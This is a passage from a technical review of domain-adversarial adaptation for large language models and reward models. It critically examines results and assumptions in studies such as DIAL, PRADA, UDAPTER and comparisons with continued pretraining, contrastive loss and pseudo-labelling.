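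In the test on long essays, the source contained fragments of student essays, usually 10 to 100 words long, and the target contained whole essays of about 200 to 600 words. DIAL closed only 14% of the gap in rank correlation, which measures how well the model's ordering of the essays matches that of human graders. Training on text prediction without a critic did as well, and so did a method that also trained the model to write the preferred source responses, which reached 0.562. DIAL did slightly better than both on linear correlation, with 0.577 against 0.567. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the two kinds of text differ too much to align easily. Length alone separates them almost perfectly, so the critic may have learned little beyond length.

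Text prediction lowered accuracy in the other three settings, unlike in the experiments with BERT. Wu and Choudhury suggest this happened because Gemma had already seen plenty of informal internet text. But other ways of using unlabelled text can help reward models. *GRAM* (2025) reports 74.7% accuracy for a reward model that first trained on unlabelled data from the target domain, compared with 56.5% without this step.

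Wu and Choudhury evaluated their models every 1,000 steps, but they don't explain how they chose which version to report. If they used target labels to choose, the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. In a further test on legal advice in Korean, they varied the mix of source and target data but kept the total fixed. Accuracy was highest with about 60% labelled source data and 40% unlabelled target data.

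### Keeping up with a changing chatbot

Reinforcement learning creates a domain shift of its own. As the chatbot changes, its responses become less like the ones that the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable. Wu and Choudhury treated the original preference data as the source and the chatbot's latest responses as the target. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the chatbot for one pass through the prompts, using the current reward model.
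2. Sample one new response to each prompt.
3. Adapt the reward model to these responses with DIAL.

The experiment used 227 prompts that test whether a chatbot can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. A larger language model classified each response as complying or refusing, to measure how often the chatbot answered harmless requests and refused harmful ones. With DIAL, the chatbot improved faster and did better on prompts it had not trained on.

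The baseline was a reward model that received no further training, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra training on preferences rather than from the critic. A fairer control would have continued training the reward model for just as long without the domain loss.

### What DIAL's theorem assumes

Wu and Choudhury support their method with a bound on the target error:

e_T(r) ≤ e_S(r) + (K/2) W₁(S, T)

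Here the error is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong preference, and K limits how fast the reward can change as the input changes. The DIAL paper matches the two terms on the right with DIAL's two losses. However, W₁ in the theorem is the distance between the two domains' prompts and responses themselves. Training the language model can't change that distance, because Korean posts stay the same however the model represents them. DIAL instead reduces the distance between the two domains' learned features.

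The bound can't be applied directly to the features instead of the original texts. It assumes that a single true reward function gives the right preferences in both domains, and it has no term like the ideal joint error η. If no text appears in both domains, one function of the texts can always give the right preferences in both. But the encoder may give a good English answer and a bad Korean answer the same features, and then no function of the features can score both correctly.

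Even for the original inputs, the theorem needs another assumption, that similar responses have similar true rewards. Suppose there is one prompt and each response is a number. In the source domain, people prefer 1 to 0. In the target domain, they prefer 0.01 to 1.01. A single true reward function can produce both preferences, because the theorem allows it to change abruptly. The two domains are only 0.01 apart. The reward model r(y) = 4y has K = 4 and a source error of σ(−4) = 0.02, so the bound on its target error is 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04, but its actual target error is σ(4) = 0.98. The proof fails because it averages over the other response in each pair and treats that average as the same function in both domains.

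Wu and Choudhury recognise that alignment can go wrong, and give an example based on their odd-one-out test. In the test, a reward model was trained on lists of five foods, four of one kind and one of another, such as four desserts and an apple. It then had to choose the odd item in lists based on a different kind of food. Source-only training averaged 31.8% accuracy, not far above the 20% from guessing, apparently because the model had learned to reward anything that wasn't a dessert. DIAL averaged 55.9% and did better on all twenty pairs of categories.

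But suppose the source lists contain fruits and one vegetable, and the target lists contain vegetables and one fruit. The model could align the features of fruits and vegetables and still learn the reward "not a fruit", which is right for every source list and wrong for every target list. The same crosswise matching can make a DANN fail. Wu and Choudhury recommend more varied target data, so that the model has to represent whether an item is the odd one out instead of what kind of food it is.

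### PRADA: hiding the domain while learning to reason

A large model can often solve a problem more reliably by writing out its reasoning first. *Distillation* trains a smaller "student" model on reasoning written by a larger "teacher", but the student may learn to imitate solutions to one kind of problem without being able to solve others. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Chain of Thought Reasoning for Smaller Models*, added a domain discriminator to this process. Their method, PRADA, has three stages:

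1. The teacher, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, writes several solutions to each source problem. Yin and colleagues keep the ones that reach the right answer.
2. The student learns a soft prompt from these solutions.
3. The student then trains on the solutions while a discriminator, attached through a reversal layer, tries to distinguish source questions from target questions.

The target questions have no answers or solutions, so only the discriminator uses them. The student models were Flan-T5-Large, which has a separate encoder and decoder, and Llama 3 8B, a decoder-only model that was trained with LoRA.

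Yin and colleagues train the soft prompt with a learning rate between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but they use a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ in the adversarial stage so that it does not undo the prompt's training. Their update rules for the student are correct, but their formula for the combined loss repeats the sign error in the 2015 paper by Ganin and colleagues.

The table shows how much PRADA changed Llama 3's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an existing method that also fine-tunes on several solutions per problem. The rows are source datasets and the columns are targets. GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith contain arithmetic word problems, and AQUA contains harder algebra. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions. The task in "Letters" is to give the last letters of several words, and the task in "Objects" is to track items that people swap.

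| Source | SVAMP | MultiArith | AQUA | Letters | StrategyQA | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.2 | +1.1 | +5.3 | −3.5 | +2.9 | +9.5 |
| Coin flips | −0.3 | +2.1 | +6.9 | +1.4 | +2.9 | +8.2 |
| Common sense | −4.8 | +8.4 | +9.0 | +4.3 | +3.3 | +1.3 |
| Dates | +2.1 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +5.7 |

PRADA did better in 20 of the 24 cases, with an average gain of 2.9 points. The four losses contradict the paper's claim that PRADA had the highest accuracy on every dataset. With Flan-T5, PRADA also did worse than the better of two other distillation methods in four of 24 cases, three of them on AQUA. Its gains in the other cases ranged from almost nothing to 48 points, with the largest on letters after training on GSM8K.

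The baseline method's accuracy on letters is 90.67% whether it is trained on coin flips, common sense or dates. Three separately trained models are unlikely to produce the same score to two decimal places, so the reported gains over the baseline on letters may not be reliable.

Yin and colleagues removed parts of PRADA and retrained Llama 3 on GSM8K to isolate the discriminator's effect. On four arithmetic targets, the full method beat plain fine-tuning by 4.5 to 8.7 points. Removing the adversarial part lowered scores by 1.8 to 5.2 points, so the discriminator seems to have helped, but the soft prompt accounted for some of the gain.

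However, the plain version in this experiment was weaker than the existing method in the main comparison. It scored 44.4% on SVAMP and 44.9% on MultiArith, compared with 52.9% and 52.1% for the existing method. Without its discriminator, PRADA would have scored at most 51.0% and 51.3% on these datasets, still below the existing method, so the discriminator mostly made up for a worse starting point.

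The experiment also can't show that hiding the domain caused the improvement. Removing the discriminator removes the target questions from training too, so the student may have benefited just from seeing them. Training the student to predict the words of those questions would have been a useful comparison.

Arithmetic targets are also the easiest case for a method that hides the domain, because the student can treat their questions much like those in GSM8K. StrategyQA requires a yes or no instead of a number, so a student that couldn't distinguish its questions from arithmetic problems would have no basis for choosing which kind of answer to write. Yet PRADA gained 2.9 points on StrategyQA after training on GSM8K, which suggests that the student could still distinguish the two kinds of question to some extent.

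## Why do the gains shrink or reverse on large pretrained models?

DIAL and PRADA mostly beat their baselines, but in other experiments on large pretrained models, domain-adversarial training made no difference or lowered accuracy. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which account for a gain disappearing but not for it becoming a loss.

### Losses after full fine-tuning

In *Synergy over Discrepancy*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models from 2023 on four tasks: summarising news, answering questions, classifying sentiment and sorting short texts by topic. One baseline, which they call MDAN, has several domain discriminators, and they credit it to the paper by Pei and colleagues that introduced MADA. MDAN updates all the model's weights, as plain fine-tuning does, and adds adversarial losses. It scored lower than plain fine-tuning on every task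 with every model.

| Model | Training | Summaries | Questions | Sentiment | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Plain | 41.2 | 64.7 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MDAN | 39.7 | 62.8 | 88.1 | 85.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Plain | 42.1 | 66.3 | 89.8 | 87.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | MDAN | 40.5 | 64.0 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| Falcon-40B | Plain | 43.2 | 68.2 | 90.4 | 88.3 |
| Falcon-40B | MDAN | 41.7 | 66.1 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

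The average deficit was 1.2 points with the smallest model and 1.5 with the largest. Each difference is small, for example nine of the 1,000 test sentences on sentiment with the 7B model. Ye and colleagues had little reason to tune MDAN carefully, because they ran it as a competitor to their own method, which came first in every column. Their table of training settings doesn't list a weight for the adversarial loss, and they have not released their code.

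The experiment also differs from unsupervised adaptation because every task had labels, so there was no unlabelled target for the model to transfer to. The domains were the four tasks themselves, so the discriminators had to distinguish a news article from a question about a document. The results therefore measure how much hiding the domain lowers performance in a setting where it has little chance to help.

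In an appendix, Ye and colleagues investigated why adaptation methods lag behind. They took three measurements while training the 13B model to summarise news and answer questions. The first, *gradient agreement*, is the cosine similarity between the gradients from different domains, which is lower if the domains pull the weights in different directions. The second is how far the weights moved. The third is the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A large rise suggests that the model has forgotten some of its pretraining. The last column of the table gives each method's score on questions.

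| Method | Gradient agreement | Weight change | Rise in perplexity | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAN | 0.12 | 1.48 | 11.5% | 64.0 |
| Matching feature averages and other moments | 0.15 | 1.32 | 9.7% | 64.9 |
| Modelling domains as a Gaussian mixture | 0.18 | 1.27 | 8.3% | 65.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.43 | 2.15 | 5.6% | 66.3 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 0.57 | 1.86 | 3.2% | 67.2 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the weaker results to conflicting gradients, overly small updates and forgetting. The figures they report are evidence against small updates as a cause, because among the three adaptation methods, the one that changed the weights least scored highest. Ranking the five methods by gradient agreement or by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by score. MDAN moved the weights less than plain fine-tuning but raised perplexity twice as much, so the direction of its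 updates seems to have caused the damage. These patterns come from only five methods, so they don't prove a cause.

### Mixed results with frozen models

In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) froze the language model and trained a small network of about 6.3 million weights on its output. The labelled data were about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews, and the target data were sentences from film reviews and financial news. The models included FinBERT, a version of BERT with extra pretraining on financial text, and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding.

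They tested a gradient reversal layer, MMD and a *supervised contrastive loss*. The contrastive loss uses source labels to pull together the features of reviews with the same label and push apart those with different labels. The table gives F1 averaged over the two labels.

| Target | Added loss | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
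| Film reviews | DANN | 0.877 | 0.910 | 0.919 | 0.848 |
| Financial news | None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| Financial news | DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| Financial news | MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Financial news | DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| Financial news | Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |

On film reviews, DANN never raised F1 by more than 0.001. On financial news, it helped the two smaller Qwen models and hurt FinBERT. Tran and colleagues conclude that adaptation helps when the frozen model contains little information about the target domain and can do harm when it already contains a lot.

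The financial results are weak evidence for this because the test set has only 93 sentences. FinBERT's fall from 0.902 to 0.796 amounts to roughly ten of them. Each number also comes from a single run, except the 8B figures, which average three runs with standard deviations of up to 0.118.

The smallest model's gain from 0.309 to 0.389 may not be a real improvement. About 61% of the sentences are positive, so a classifier that always predicted "positive" would score 0.38, and one that always predicted "negative" would score 0.28. The model may only have switched from mostly negative predictions to mostly positive ones. Its score of 0.637 with DANN and MMD together is too high to be explained this way.

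The same 93 sentences were also the only unlabelled financial text available for training, so the discriminator saw very few examples from the target domain. The order of training mattered much more than the discriminator. When Tran and colleagues used all three losses to adapt the 8B model to film reviews and then to financial news, it scored 0.944, compared with 0.428 when they used the same losses but skipped the film reviews.

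### Alignment that fails in larger models

Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024), in *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, trained models to generate the word "positive" or "negative" for each review, using labelled reviews from one product type and unlabelled reviews from another. They mainly used T5, an encoder-decoder model, and trained only a small set of vectors that rescale its internal values. On transfer from clothing to films, DANN reached 52.3% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same model reached 76.5% when trained without film reviews, so the adversarial training probably failed outright. They tested DANN on only this pair of domains.

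They looked more closely at UDAPTER, which reduces MMD at every layer. In the table, continued pretraining means training the model to predict words in unlabelled reviews from both domains before training it on the source labels. T0 is a 3B model already trained to follow instructions.

| Model | UDAPTER | Continued pretraining | Labels from both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | 78.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
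| T5 XL (3B) | 65.2% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| T0 (3B) | 51.8% | 93.8% | 92.2% |

UDAPTER performed worse on more capable models. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the goal of domain invariance differs too much from that of instruction tuning. Batch size offers a simpler explanation, since they used batches of eight examples for T5 Base and batches of one for the two larger models. MMD compares distributions, so it needs several examples from each domain. With one review from each, it is zero only when both have identical features. Minimizing it over many batches would push all reviews towards the same vector, whatever their sentiment.

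UDAPTER's schedule would make this worse. Its loss is λL_task + (1 − λ)L_MMD, where λ rises from 0 to 1, so training starts with all the weight on alignment, whereas DANN's usual schedule starts with none on alignment. These results are therefore stronger evidence against aligning with small batches, which large models often require, than evidence that scale itself makes alignment harmful.

### Does pretraining already cover the target?

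A model pretrained on millions of film reviews may already represent them much like product reviews. Adversarial training would then have little left to align.

Image experiments are consistent with part of this explanation. *UDA-Bench* tested transfer from photographs to clip art. With source-only training, the newer Swin network classified 55.5% of the clip art correctly, compared with 44.9% for ResNet-50. The best adaptation result the study cites for ResNet-50 was 54.5%, so replacing the network helped as much as adapting it. *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2022) similarly found that, on DomainNet, a newer network pretrained on a larger image collection beat existing adaptation methods without any adaptation.

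In *UDA-Bench*, the best method's relative gain on this pair fell from 20% with ResNet-50 to 7% with Swin, or from about nine percentage points to about four. Swin still misclassified 44% of the clip art without adaptation, so the gain didn't shrink for lack of errors. Both networks had learned from the same ImageNet images, so exposure to the target can't explain the difference. Swin's design seems to produce features that depend less on visual style, which leaves fewer of the errors that alignment can fix.

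The language models' flat results on film reviews fit the explanation, but Tran and colleagues suggest that high scores could also partly reflect memorised test examples, because the reviews come from a public benchmark that may have been in the models' pretraining data.

Uppaal and colleagues tested coverage more directly by varying which unlabelled reviews they trained T5 on before training it on labelled clothing reviews. If T5's original pretraining had covered film reviews well enough, training it on more of them would have made no difference.

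| Unlabelled reviews | Accuracy on clothing | Accuracy on films |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing only | 93.3% | 76.5% |
| Films only | 92.9% | 82.3% |
| Both | 93.5% | 83.3% |

Training on film reviews raised T5's accuracy on them by nearly seven points, so its pretraining had not made them redundant. But T5 is small and old by current standards. In the DIAL experiments with the newer Gemma, training on informal posts lowered accuracy, perhaps because Gemma's pretraining already covered that kind of text well. Pretraining coverage probably explains why some gains vanish, but it doesn't explain why accuracy falls, because a discriminator has little to remove and should do little harm if the model already represents the domains similarly.

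### Class and domain in separate directions

Transfer may not require domain-invariant features. In the earlier example of clocks and butterflies, a classifier trained on sketches also worked on photographs because separate features encoded class and domain. Shen, Jones and colleagues worked out when contrastive pretraining produces features like these.

Contrastive pretraining matches altered versions of the same image, which it makes by random cropping and recolouring. A small crop from a clock photograph may look much like a crop from a clock sketch, and this links the two kinds of image. Let the strength of the link between two images be

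- ρ if they have the same class and domain,
- α if they have the same class but different domains,
- β if they have the same domain but different classes,
- γ if both differ.

With one image of each kind, the encoder can learn four basic patterns of features. The last column of the table gives each pattern's strength, which is an eigenvalue of the matrix of links.

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
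|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ + α + β + γ |
| Domain | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ρ − α + β − γ |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ |
| Crossed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ρ − α − β + γ |

An encoder with room for three features keeps the three strongest patterns. If ρ = 10, α = 2, β = 3 and γ = 1, the strengths are 16, 10, 8 and 6, so the encoder drops the crossed pattern, which has strength 6. A classifier trained on sketches then uses the class pattern and labels both photographs correctly. If α and γ swap values, the class pattern falls to 6 and the crossed pattern rises to 8. The encoder then keeps the crossed pattern instead of the class pattern, and the same classifier labels both photographs incorrectly.

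Pretraining therefore works in this example, without the encoder having to remove information about the domain, if α and β are both larger than γ. This means a clock photograph has to be easier to confuse with either a clock sketch or a butterfly photograph than with a butterfly sketch. Shen, Jones and colleagues extend the result to many images and classes, although they acknowledge that their model of the links is highly simplified.

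They estimated the links on twelve pairs of DomainNet styles by training classifiers to distinguish the kinds of image. A formula based on α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in how well contrastive pretraining transferred, after allowing for the difficulty of each target. For DANN and the other baselines, it explained only 21% on average, so the links seem to matter specifically for pretraining.

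The near-perpendicular class and domain directions mentioned earlier had a cosine similarity of less than 0.02. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space typically have a similarity about that close to zero. The similarity between the directions that predict the same class in the two domains is more informative. It averaged 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, well above chance.

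The theory is about training on altered images, which differs from word prediction, but language models show signs of the same behaviour. Uppaal and colleagues plotted T5's features after continued pretraining and found that clothing and film reviews stayed apart, although a single line could separate positive from negative reviews in both. UDALM likewise improved accuracy without bringing the domains closer together. This would explain why a discriminator adds nothing to a well-pretrained model, but for accuracy to fall, the discriminator must also damage something.

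### Does alignment erode specialised features?

FinBERT's features are useful because its developers trained it on financial text. Tran and colleagues argue that gradient reversal makes the small network on top discard financial features because they reveal the domain, and that the classifier loses information about sentiment as a result. FinBERT itself can't forget in this experiment because its weights are frozen. Ye and colleagues let all the weights change, and the large rise in perplexity with MDAN suggests that the model lost some of what it learned in pretraining.

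Erosion is plausible, but FinBERT's loss could also have other causes, such as the different share of positive examples in the two domains. About 49% of the source reviews are positive, compared with 61% of the financial sentences. If the features had the same distribution in both domains, the error rates on the two domains would add up to at least 12 points, which is about the size of the loss. The discriminator's weight was only 0.1, so the match was probably far from perfect, but even a partial match could have caused some of these errors.

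MMD also encourages features that are similar across domains, yet FinBERT scored 0.923 with it, slightly higher than without it. If discarding financial features were the only problem, MMD should have lowered the score too. But the MMD loss had half the discriminator's weight, so it may have changed the features very little.

Training a new task head on target labels, as Johansson and colleagues did with digits, could help distinguish between these explanations. If the new head restored FinBERT's original score, the discriminator would have mismatched the classes rather than erased sentiment. The test would require more than 93 labelled sentences.

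### When the right answer depends on the domain

When a model generates text, the right output often depends on where the input came from, whereas a positive review should get the label "positive" whether it is about a novel or a kettle. Uppaal and colleagues point out that the usual argument for invariance assumes a clear boundary between classes, which generative tasks lack.

Suppose a chatbot should answer English questions in English and Korean questions in Korean. If its features had the same distribution for both, it would answer the same share q of each in Korean. It would then use the wrong language for q of the English questions and 1 − q of the Korean ones, so the two error rates would add up to 1. This is an extreme case of the lower bound on error under invariance.

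Some tasks depend on the domain more than others. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested how well Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B transfer from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and from an engineering advice forum to a cooking forum. It measured the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which another language model chose the output over a human-written reference.

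Before fine-tuning, Llama's win rate was 45.0% on Reddit summaries and 16.0% on news. Fine-tuning on Reddit summaries raised these to 59.6% and 36.1%, which still left a gap of more than 23 points. On advice, the win rates after fine-tuning on engineering answers were 60.7% for engineering and 60.1% for cooking. News summaries follow conventions of tone and structure that Reddit summaries don't, while readers of both advice forums welcome clear and direct answers.

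Even on advice, the scores may miss differences in style. When someone asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering answers explained at length how the vegetables keep fat from running off the pan, smoking and catching fire. Karouzos and colleagues note that the judge accepts such answers as helpful although they don't sound like a cook's. A model that couldn't tell cooking questions from engineering ones would have no basis for changing its style.

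The study didn't include a domain discriminator, so it doesn't measure how much harm one would do here. The harm may be limited, because a generative model can still use domain information from vectors that aren't inputs to the discriminator.

### What counts as a domain in mixed data?

A discriminator needs a domain label for every text. "Book reviews" and "kitchen reviews" are natural labels, but the data used to fine-tune large models often mix tasks, topics, formats and languages. If the labels are dataset names, adversarial training pushes the model to remove information about all of these from its representations, including information it needs to perform the tasks.

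In the study by Ye and colleagues, for example, the word distributions of the news-summary and question-answering data differed by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of the news-summary and topic data differed by 0.55. Telling the news-summary data from the question-answering data partly means recognising the task, which the model must do to give the right kind of output.

Their own method groups similar tasks and trains on each group in turn, rather than treating every dataset as a separate domain to be matched with the others. With the 7B model, two groups of similar tasks gave an exact-match score of 64.8% on questions, compared with 64.2% for four groups of one task each, 63.9% for two random groups, and 63.1% for a single group of all four tasks. These differences are small, but they suggest that dataset names are not always the most useful boundaries between domains.

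This explanation has the least direct evidence. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would keep the texts fixed and change only the discriminator's labels, for instance from dataset to language or writing style. Avram and colleagues came closest by using separate discriminators for language and product type, but they didn't compare this with a single combined label.

### Other ways to adapt a large model

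Continued pretraining, a supervised contrastive loss and pseudo-labelling can all adapt a model without hiding the domain. They need different data.

| Method | Data needed besides source labels | Example of a gain on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Unlabelled target text | 76.5% → 83.3% accuracy, clothing → films (T5) |
| Supervised contrastive loss | None | 0.902 → 0.978 F1, reviews → financial news (FinBERT) |
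| Pseudo-labelling | Target prompts and a stronger model | 36.1% → 83.4% win rate, Reddit → news summaries (Llama) |

**Continued pretraining** has the broadest support of the three. Uppaal and colleagues compared it with UDAPTER on 40 pairs of domains. On Amazon reviews, the averages were 89.3% and 89.0%, which is not a significant difference. On natural language inference, continued pretraining averaged 74.1% and UDAPTER 70.2%, while a model trained on labels from both domains averaged 78.1%. Continued pretraining was also more stable over three runs, with a standard deviation that never exceeded 2.5 points, while UDAPTER's exceeded 15 on three of the 40 pairs. The method also works with GPT-2, a decoder that predicts the next word, where it reached 75.8% on clothing → films, compared with 66.0% for UDAPTER.

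Word prediction may help because some of the missing words reveal the label. To fill the gap in "I really ___ the movie, it was a fascinating watch", a model has to connect "fascinating" with words like "loved". Uppaal and colleagues tested this by controlling which words T5 had to predict, then fine-tuning it on only a few source labels. Accuracy on film reviews was clearly higher when the hidden words were strongly associated with a label than when they were uninformative. Hiding words at random worked best on film reviews, probably because the informative words differ between films and clothing.

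On one GPU, 15,000 steps of the extra training phase took about two hours for T5 Base and eight for the 3B models. A version that trained on word prediction and source labels together did equally well and needed no separate phase. But the DIAL experiments showed that word prediction doesn't always help.

**A supervised contrastive loss** is the easiest to apply because it needs no target data, so it could also be used for domain generalisation. It makes classes more distinct without requiring the domains to look alike, which may be why it suited FinBERT. But FinBERT's gain was only about seven sentences in one run. The same loss lowered the 4B model's score on financial news from 0.632 to 0.613 and made FinBERT slightly worse on film reviews.

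**Pseudo-labelling** trains a model on labels or answers that another model produced for the target domain. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, a 70B Llama model wrote summaries of news articles, and the 8B model learned to imitate them. The 8B model's win rate on news rose to 83.4%, compared with 54.9% after training on human-written news summaries.

Most of this gain seems to come from learning to write summaries the way a stronger model does, rather than from adaptation. The judge compared every output with a human-written summary, so a model that imitated those summaries perfectly would win only about half the time. The judge evidently rates the 70B model's style higher than the human one. The win rate on Reddit summaries also rose, from 59.6% to 95.7%, although the 8B model had trained only on news. The gap between the two domains did narrow, from 23.5 points to 12.3.

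Pseudo-labelling also made the outputs much less varied. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each article and measured diversity as one minus their average similarity in meaning. Diversity was 0.06 or 0.07 after pseudo-labelling with most training methods, compared with 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning on human-written summaries from both domains. Near-identical summaries are acceptable if they are accurate, but the same lack of variety would make a creative-writing tool less useful.

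The method needs little target data. Training on a tenth of the machine-written summaries gave a win rate of 83.7%, as good as training on all of them. Similarly, in *UDA-Bench*, removing three quarters of the target images lowered the accuracy of image adaptation methods, including DANN, by only about one point. Collecting more unlabelled target data is therefore unlikely to restore the gains these methods have lost on newer models.
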